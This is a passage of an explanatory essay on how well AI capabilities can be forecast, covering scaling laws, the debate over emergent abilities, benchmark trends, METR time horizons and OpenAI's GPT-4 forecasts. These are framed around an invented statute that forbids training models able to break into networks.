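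They also looked at ten tests that two research groups had both used, and showed three where the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one group's results but improved steadily in the other's. The groups had used different model designs and question formats, including different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, one group's models covered too narrow a range of loss for a trend to appear. Problems like this are fixable, and the paper says that its findings describe current practice and that better techniques may overcome these problems. In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues still cite the 39% figure, and add that carefully chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

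### Why a better loss can mean a wrong answer

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identify one reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the correct option more probability than any other. Loss on the correct answer depends only on the probability of that answer, so it doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided.

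Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2%, each of three wrong options 1%, and the rest to other text. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 3% but one wrong option 4%. Its loss on the correct answer is better than the small model's, at 3.51 instead of 3.91, but it gets the question wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

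Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five model families by calculating, for each question, how closely a model's result correlated with its training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log probability of the correct answer. The share fell to about 40% when they compared that probability with those of the wrong options, and fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. Some of the same researchers had earlier traced sudden jumps in ability to the choice of metric, and had used smoother measures such as the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the model's probabilities. In this study, the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability.

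Averaging over many questions doesn't fully solve this, because the errors may not cancel. Moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them can overtake the correct answer. A model breaking into a network isn't choosing from four listed options, so the mechanism doesn't apply exactly. But its success also depends on choosing a command that works over plausible ones that fail, which average loss measures poorly.

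### Why the studies reach different results

The accurate forecasts have a good deal in common, as their ranges and errors show.

| Study | Method | Largest model predicted | Compute relative to the largest run or latest point in the fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | Two-stage | 13 billion parameters | About 200 times | 4.2 points (mean) |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Direct | 17 billion | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points (mean) |
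| Hu and colleagues | Learned, during the run | 12 billion | Up to 5 times | 2.0 points (mean) |
| Patel and colleagues | Proxy, during the run | 7 billion | About 18 times | 2.4 points (root mean square) |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, Delphi test | Hinted | 25 billion | 1,000 times | Within 3 points |

Most of these errors are averages over several tests, whereas a statute would name one ability. Averaging can change how predictable the same experiments look. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tests from a study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported clear trends in averages over many tests but acknowledged that single tests were harder to predict.

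The size of the extrapolation also matters. The largest run in the table used about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the invented company plans one about 90 times larger. The company can shorten the extrapolation by training bigger test models, but this costs more. A developer that spends 1% of its budget on small runs will still have to extrapolate at least a hundredfold.

The tests differ most. Researchers usually work with public benchmarks that have many questions, known answers and scores from many earlier models, while a test of expert break-ins may have a few dozen tasks. If a model attempts each of n tasks once and its true success rate is p, chance alone can produce a standard error of up to √(p(1 − p)/n). At a success rate of 38%, this is 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 tasks, but 7.7 for 40. Repeating the attempts reduces the error but adds to the cost. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate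 that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model. Five attempts at each of 40 tasks would then cost $600,000 to $1 million for a single model. A forecast needs results from several models, though smaller ones would cost less to run.

### From a forecast to a chance of crossing the line

Suppose the legislature in the invented case defines the offence so that a model has the forbidden ability if it succeeds on at least 50% of a fixed set of expert tasks. On 1 March, the company's forecasters tell the head of research that the new model will probably score 38%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points.

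If forecast errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, she can calculate the chance that the model will cross the line. The line is 12 points above the forecast of 38%. With a standard error of 15 points, that is 0.8 standard errors, and the chance of crossing it is about 21%. With the same forecast but a standard error of 5 points, the line would be 2.4 standard errors away and the chance would be 0.8%.

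| Standard error | Chance of crossing if the forecast is 38% | Chance of crossing if the forecast is 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 10 points | 12% | 88% |
| 15 points | 21% | 79% |
| 30 points | 34% | 66% |

Better forecasting therefore moves the chance towards 0 or 100%, depending on which side of the line the forecast falls.

The 15-point figure is invented, but it lies within the range of the evidence. If errors are normally distributed, mean errors of 2 to 4 points on familiar tests correspond to standard errors of about 2.5 to 5 points. For hard tests, the median error of 21 points from ordinary fits corresponds to a standard error of about 31, and the hinted method's median error of 4.3 corresponds to about 6. A real developer may not have a reliable standard error. Hu and colleagues checked their ranges against results, but Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that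 they don't provide calibrated intervals.

Assuming that errors follow a normal curve also makes the forecast look more reliable than it is. Scores can't go below 0 or above 100%, and misses as large as 88 points suggest that extreme errors are more common than a normal curve implies. Errors may also be biased in one direction. If the forecast covers only pre-training, and post-training and better tools then add 10 points, the expected score is 48%. With the same standard error of 15 points, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 45%.

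## The dispute over emergent abilities

Since 2022, researchers have argued about how often scores stay flat in small models and then jump in larger ones, and whether anyone could predict a jump. The invented statute raises the same problem, because weak models usually fail completely at breaking into a defended network.

### Abilities that appear only in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the paper's charts, a score typically stays near chance as training compute grows and then rises well above it. The paper concludes that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

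"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives the example of a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The GPT-3 and LaMDA model families scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and LaMDA's at about 10²³.

Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about five times more compute (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), so the developers had misjudged why GPT-3 failed.

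Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability appears at a fixed model size. Better training data, for example, can make an ability appear in a smaller model. They also acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, which became the main objection to their claim.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and p rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer has n tokens and counts only when all of them are right, then

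success ≈ pⁿ,

provided that errors on different tokens are independent. For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising p from 50% to 80% adds only 11 percentage points to the success rate, while the smaller increase from 80% to 99% adds about 80. A short test makes early progress even harder to see. A model with p at 50% has about a 91% chance of getting none of 100 questions right, but it would get about ten right out of 10,000.

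To test the argument, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems. They counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, instead of counting the answers that were wholly right. Under the new scoring, the jumps became steady improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance under the original scoring.

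Over 92% of the claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, relied on one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match or multiple choice. When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score for LaMDA, the jumps disappeared. They also created a jump on purpose. A set of image models improved smoothly at reconstructing pictures, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off.

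Gaps between model sizes can exaggerate a jump too. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The jump from 8% to 80% spans a thirteenfold increase in size with no model in between. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the success rates per digit are about 22%, 43% and 93%. Those rates rise slightly faster per doubling of model size between the first two models than between the last two.

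In an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper more cautiously says that some claimed abilities appear to be products of the analysis, and that language models may still have genuinely emergent ones. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on the correct answers to six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, but this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

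### Loss thresholds

Some jumps in ability remain when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mix of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's loss with its scores on 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, two broad exams and two versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

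Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability of the correct answer began to rise only at the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but this was not a sign of knowledge, because the models did no better than 0.75 before the threshold. On a question with four options, a model gets 0.75 by giving every option 25%. A model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, so it can halve its score by spreading its probability evenly, without learning any answers.

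Loss is the quantity that developers predict best, so a forecaster who knew the loss threshold for an ability could predict whether a planned run would cross it. But Du and colleagues found the figure of 2.2 by training models that crossed it, and no one can make that observation for an ability that no model has yet. The figure is also specific to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so another company could not simply adopt it.

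Thresholds may also differ slightly between model sizes. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studied how models recall sequences from earlier in their input. In one test, models of all sizes gained the ability at a loss of about 0.065. In another, the smallest model gained it at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

### Identical plans, different models

Charts of ability against model size usually show one training run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and other random choices in training. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could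 do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A chart with one run per size would show a sudden jump wherever the run at one size failed and the run at the next size up succeeded.

The two groups remained when Zhao, Qin and colleagues used a continuous error measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 language models. Training these from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they randomised the final layers of a finished model and trained it further with 80 different seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the new training data, some of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near 0% on a multiple-choice exam, while others scored at least 25%, the level of chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored around chance or above. However, much of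 the difference between the two groups came from whether a model had learned to answer in the right format, a much simpler skill than breaking into networks.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation in ordinary pre-training. The study examined ten runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, of Pythia, a public family of models. On a simple repetition task, some of the smaller models never learned to give the right answer, and the others learned it at different times. All runs at the two largest sizes succeeded. The probability of the right token rose abruptly, just as the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, it gained most of the ability.

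This limits any forecast the invented company could make on 1 March. If seven out of ten runs of its exact plan would produce a model that can break into networks, the head of research can know at most that the chance is 70%. Even if she chooses the seed, she can't tell before the run whether it will produce such a model.

It isn't clear how much this matters for a frontier model. All of these experiments used small models, and the larger ones were usually more consistent. In one experiment on English grammar, however, the larger models were less consistent. The smaller models scored around 70%, while most larger ones scored 100% and a few scored 0% because they had learned a different rule. Repeating a frontier training run dozens of times to check would be prohibitively expensive.

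### What "cannot be predicted" means

Patel and colleagues note that many people took the original claim about emergence as evidence against forecasting. Krakauer and colleagues ask what "cannot be predicted" means in that claim. They argue that in complexity science, a system shows emergence when its parts become organised so that a shorter description can predict its behaviour. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from quantities such as pressure, without tracking every molecule.

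On this view, researchers would have to find a new organisation inside the model to establish emergence. A jump in a test score is not enough, and emergence need not be sudden or surprising. Krakauer and colleagues complain that most of the roughly 100 papers surveyed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti and colleagues, 2025) equate emergence with sudden appearance. McKenzie (2025), a physicist, similarly defines emergence by novelty in the review *Emergence*, and says that nobody has established whether unpredictability is necessary for it.

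Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, regards these abilities as emergent and argues that debates about metrics and loss thresholds overlook the complex dynamics that produce them. The essay cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect a network as much as replacing all its starting weights. Some properties of a model can still be predictable despite this sensitivity. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that training loss across 80 seeds formed a single smooth cluster, even though exam results split into groups.

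A criminal court doesn't have to decide what counts as emergence. It does have to separate three claims that people often merge:

- An underlying quantity, such as the chance of getting each token right, changes smoothly.
- The score on the task jumps.
- Someone could have forecast the jump.

As the ten-token example shows, a task score can jump even when the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Neither the jump nor the smooth change is enough to establish whether a forecast was possible. A smooth quantity helps forecasters only if they have measured it in smaller models and know how it relates to success on the task. An abrupt change can still be predictable, for instance if it happens at a known level of loss.

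### Attempts to see a jump coming

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast when scores would rise above chance, using models that were still at or near chance. They relied on the fact that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters on varying numbers of examples, D, and estimated the pre-training loss, E, at which scores began to rise. They then fitted

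E = k(log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants for each task. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which larger models' scores began to rise. That margin is fairly wide, since by the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, going from 3 billion to 13 billion parameters with a trillion training tokens lowers loss by only about 0.1, though the models in this study were trained on different text.

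Snell and colleagues next left out the more advanced checkpoints to test how early the method would work. It could forecast the rise from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, a broad exam, and 3.9 times less on GSM8K. The figure was 2.3 on a test of grammatical judgement and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. They contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts across a thousandfold increase in compute, on tasks where smaller models had already begun to improve. The hinted method of van Adrichem and colleagues, which also works by helping weak models, later forecast a GSM8K score across a thousandfold increase. To forecast from a model with four times less compute, the invented company would need to train a test model on about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the compute planned for the full run.

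The same team also made a forecast that it could not check. Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The method predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a single task may be less effective for agents that must combine many skills, such as a model breaking into a network.

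Other methods use warning signs that appear during the run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random seeds, and tracked when each learned to continue a repeated sequence. Before a model can do this, part of its network learns to attend to the previous token. That precursor appeared a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training run, before the ability. A rule based on training loss was equally good at ranking the runs by when they would gain the ability, but gave only 50 steps' notice.

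Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and tested it on new runs. The predicted interval contained the true time in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. In a language designed to make attending to the previous token useful for its own sake, the precursor alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs where Howe had made the ability impossible to learn. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required early signs of the behaviour.

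Across 80 runs, the warning typically came 84% of the way from the start of training to the ability's appearance. If the invented company had an equally good signal and it appeared on day 20 of pre-training, the ability would follow on about day 24, giving the head of research about four days to stop the run. The method also requires researchers to know which internal change comes before the ability, and Howe tested it only on small models and simple abilities.

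### Success on the task is what the statute forbids

Legislators have good reason to define an offence by success on a task, because a model that completes nine of the ten steps needed to enter a hospital's network has not gained access. Snell and colleagues make the same point about policy in general, that the measure that matters most may be inherently all-or-nothing. Replacing it with a smoother measure may improve the forecast but doesn't change what the statute forbids.

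Suppose each expert task in the invented statute takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the legal line is again success on 50% of the tasks. The company has two small test models, one trained with ten times the compute of the other. The smaller model completes each step 50% of the time and the larger 70%. On a test of 40 tasks, the smaller will probably complete none and the larger about one. The company can predict very little from those totals about a model trained with 1,000 times the compute of the larger one.

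The record of individual steps is much more informative. The failure rate per step fell from 50% to 30%. If each further tenfold increase in compute also multiplies the rate by 0.6, three more increases would bring it down to about 6.5%. The planned model would then complete about 51% of the tasks, just over the threshold.

Even this forecast doesn't settle the legal question. The model will complete about 42% of the tasks if the true multiplier is 0.65, and about 60% if it is 0.55. In real attacks, unlike in the example, steps differ in difficulty, a model can often retry after a failure, and a single step it can't do will block the whole attack.

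The company has this information only if someone recorded the steps. If its testers wrote down only whether each break-in succeeded, the head of research would have seen scores of zero and perhaps one out of 40. An expert witness might later rerun the old models, score every step and find a smooth curve leading up to the line. That would be evidence that someone could have predicted the result, but not that she had predicted it on 1 March.

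## Trends measured across released models

The invented company's small test models may all score near zero at breaking into networks, while rivals have already released large models that do much better. A forecaster can collect the scores of many released models, plot them against training compute or release date, and extend the trend. Researchers call this method observational because the forecaster trains no models and uses those that others chose to build. The forecast can start from models close in size to the planned one. But released models also differ in data, design and post-training, and the forecaster can't hold any of these fixed.

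### A few abilities behind many tests

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) helped establish the approach by relating scores on BIG-Bench to training compute. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen found that compute predicted performance across the whole collection of tasks but not on individual ones. A statute that names one ability would therefore rely on the kind of prediction that compute did not support.

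The other paper, *Observational scaling laws and the predictability of language model performance* by Ruan and colleagues, starts from a table of many models' scores on different tests. Models that score well on one test tend to score well on the others. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum, called PC-1, accounted for around 80% of the variation, and Ruan and colleagues treated it as a measure of general capability. A forecaster can then predict a model's general capability and convert it into an expected score on a particular test.

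Two models with the same PC-1 can still differ at breaking into networks, and their compute may not help predict the difference. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a later and larger set of models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They found that three components explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute.

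### The best score that a compute budget has bought

Zhang and colleagues mainly asked what score a developer can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, after good post-training. They used about 5,000 evaluations from public leaderboards and tested another 2,400 open-weight models themselves, with releases up to March 2026. The six tests covered instruction-following, mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and two kinds of reasoning.

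They did not fit a curve to the average model. For each level of compute they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below, which they call the capability boundary:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

C is the pre-training compute of the base model, y₀ is the curve's floor and y₀ + L is its ceiling. The constants a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary was 83% on instruction-following, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

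To see whether the boundary lasts, the team divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period and checked it on the next. If the boundary had not moved, 98% of the newer models should still fall below it. On four of the six tests, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%. The main exception was mathematics, where more newer models than expected exceeded the boundary. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on hard mathematics rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it rose from 15% to 52%. Results were similar for the models that the team tested itself, with most exceptions again in mathematics.

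The two-point figure is based on how many models crossed the boundary, so it is not an error in the predicted score. A model that crossed by 1 point counts the same as one that crossed by 30. On this measure, the S-shaped curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues checked each curve only within the range of compute that both periods shared, so these checks don't show how well it would predict the results of a larger run than any in the data.

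The boundary would help the head of research more in ruling the ability out than in predicting it. If the statutory line is far above the boundary for her compute budget, few comparable models have crossed that line. If the line is below the boundary, her model could cross it, but she can't tell from the boundary how likely that is, since models with similar compute score very differently after post-training. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of recipe or architecture could raise the boundary, and a company at the frontier may be trying to invent one.

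### Forecasts with a date

Leading companies rarely publish their training compute any more, but everyone knows when they release a model. Pimpale and colleagues therefore tested release date as an alternative. They took 38 models, fitted each method to the older ones and predicted the best scores among the newer ones. Some methods went straight to the score, while others first predicted PC-1 or an Elo rating, based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The typical (root-mean-square) errors, in percentage points, were:

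| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A model's release date is a proxy for both larger training runs and better methods, while compute captures only the first. Some of the test windows lasted two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be a year or more ahead.

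In February 2025 the team used the Elo method to forecast how AI agents would perform on three tests. The "simple" forecasts assume basic tools and prompts, and the "best" ones assume the strongest publicly known set-up.

| Test | January 2026, simple | January 2026, best | Date of a strong score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
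| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | none given | 1.0, the expert baseline, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two tests assume the best set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast of 87% for January was probably a little high. A miss of about six points is smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because they fitted most of their curves to models from before the rise of reasoning models. Other extrapolations from that time were too low. Todd (2026) concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his March 2025 extrapolation of the trend to the end of 2026 was too slow.

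Elicitation made a bigger difference than the choice of forecasting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple set-up, and 62% with the best public set-up known to use the same model. If the law set a limit of 50%, the same model would be legal when tested with the first set-up and illegal when tested with the second.

### Time horizons

Scores on any fixed test eventually reach the maximum and can no longer show progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in units that have no maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully in 50% of attempts. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the AI usually finishes faster.

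METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, which number over a hundred and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which in terms of the logarithm of task length is

success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. If k is 1 and H is 16 hours, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The curve describes an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length it always solved a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

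The original study found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. Over two years, a two-hour horizon would grow to about 22 hours at the slower rate and 128 hours at the faster one.

METR's tasks have since become too short to measure the most capable models well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Above that length, chance can change an estimate greatly. If the longest tasks take 16 hours and k is 1, a model that solves 70% of them has an estimated horizon of 37 hours, and one that solves 80% has an estimated horizon of 64 hours. With 20 such tasks, chance alone could easily produce that ten-point difference. In June, METR (2026) ran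 Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities, although the results were consistent with a model roughly on trend.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

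The gap may be even larger in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Breaking into a hospital's defended network has a clear test of success, as METR's tasks do, but the setting is much messier than a self-contained exercise.

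### One scale for many tests

The research group Epoch AI avoids the ceiling in another way. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using the results of models tested on several of them to estimate how hard each benchmark is. Models that score well on harder benchmarks get a higher index value. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts an index value back into an expected score. A forecaster can therefore extend the index to a future date and convert the projected value into a benchmark score, the same two-step method that Pimpale and colleagues used.

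The leading models have similar scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. That two-point revision is as large as the gap between first and second place in Lee's comparison. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that Epoch has also changed its statistical method to give better-justified uncertainty estimates.

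The order changes when Lee separates the subjects. Astra leads in mathematics with 170, but Fable 5.1 beats it in software engineering, 167 to 164. By November, newer versions of these two models topped the overall index, yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees on tasks from Epoch's work. Even with an accurate forecast of the index, the head of research would still have to predict the particular ability and how well the model would use it outside a test.

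### When the slope changes

Every extrapolation assumes that progress will continue at the rate seen in the data. METR examined that assumption in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted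 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much it supports the estimate.

A level of ability that is 24 months away on the old trend would arrive in under 13 months if progress continued at 1.9 times the old rate. The wait would be between about 9 and 16 months across the confidence interval, and about 22 months at the lowest estimate, 1.1 times the old rate.

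A change of slope is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. If an index rises by 12 points a year, a one-off jump of 6 points brings every later level forward by six months. If the slope doubles instead, a level that was two years away arrives one year early, and a level that was four years away arrives two years early. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change of slope, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic's staff could therefore see a change of slope that an outside forecaster might reasonably have missed.

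A forecast based on compute would also have missed the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance with research now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

If so, the new rate may not be stable either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that better models could speed up the research that produces the next ones, so that progress keeps accelerating. Cotra also points out that new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to sustain the current pace. Extending the new trend in a straight line could therefore underestimate or overestimate future progress.

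### The field and the single run

These methods are better at predicting when some developer will reach a capability level than whether a particular planned run will. Pimpale and colleagues forecast the performance of the best model available at a given date, and most models released around that date are worse. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. If the leaders are forecast to cross the statutory threshold in June, a company that far behind would cross it around the end of the year.

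Predicting that some company's model will cross the line is easier than predicting that a particular company's will, and the difference is smaller for leading companies but doesn't disappear. Suppose ten companies are each training a model this spring, and each has an independent 30% chance of crossing the line. The chance that at least one will is about 97%. The true figure would be lower, because companies share methods and suppliers and their results are therefore not independent. But an expert could still be nearly certain that a prohibited model will exist by summer, while each head of research correctly believes that her own model probably won't cross the line.

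## Forecasts by developers and expert panels, checked against results

A head of research may sincerely believe on 1 March that her model will stay below the line, but a court can judge that belief only from what she and others wrote, said and did at the time. Many of the forecasts described so far were backtests, in which researchers checked whether a method would have predicted results that already existed. Anyone running a backtest can try several methods and report the one that worked. Forecasts recorded before the result are better evidence of how well anyone can predict, and a prosecutor might also find such forecasts in a company's files.

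### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI made two such forecasts for GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, the first was a forecast of the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. Staff trained smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

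L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is training compute, c is the floor, and a and b come from the fit. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The team made the forecast shortly after the run began, but used no results from the run, so it could presumably have made the same forecast on the first day. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

The second forecast was about capability. HumanEval is a set of problems that ask a model to write short Python functions, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, over a group of problems, roughly

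−mean[ln(pass rate)] = α / C^k,

with constants α and k. The direct law that Krajewski and colleagues later fitted to whole benchmarks has the same shape. OpenAI fitted its version to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

The formula predicts the geometric mean of the pass rates, whereas most people would quote the ordinary average. A model that solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10% has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. The invented statute counts the share of tasks a model completes, so an accurate forecast of the geometric mean could still lead to a wrong prediction about whether the model crosses the statute's threshold.

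OpenAI registered its forecasts of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training finished, using only information available before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one shown in the published chart. The forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

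The formula uses the logarithm of each pass rate, and a pass rate near zero is difficult or impossible to estimate. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given enough attempts. This matters for the statute because it excludes abilities that small models lack entirely, which probably include breaking into a defended network.

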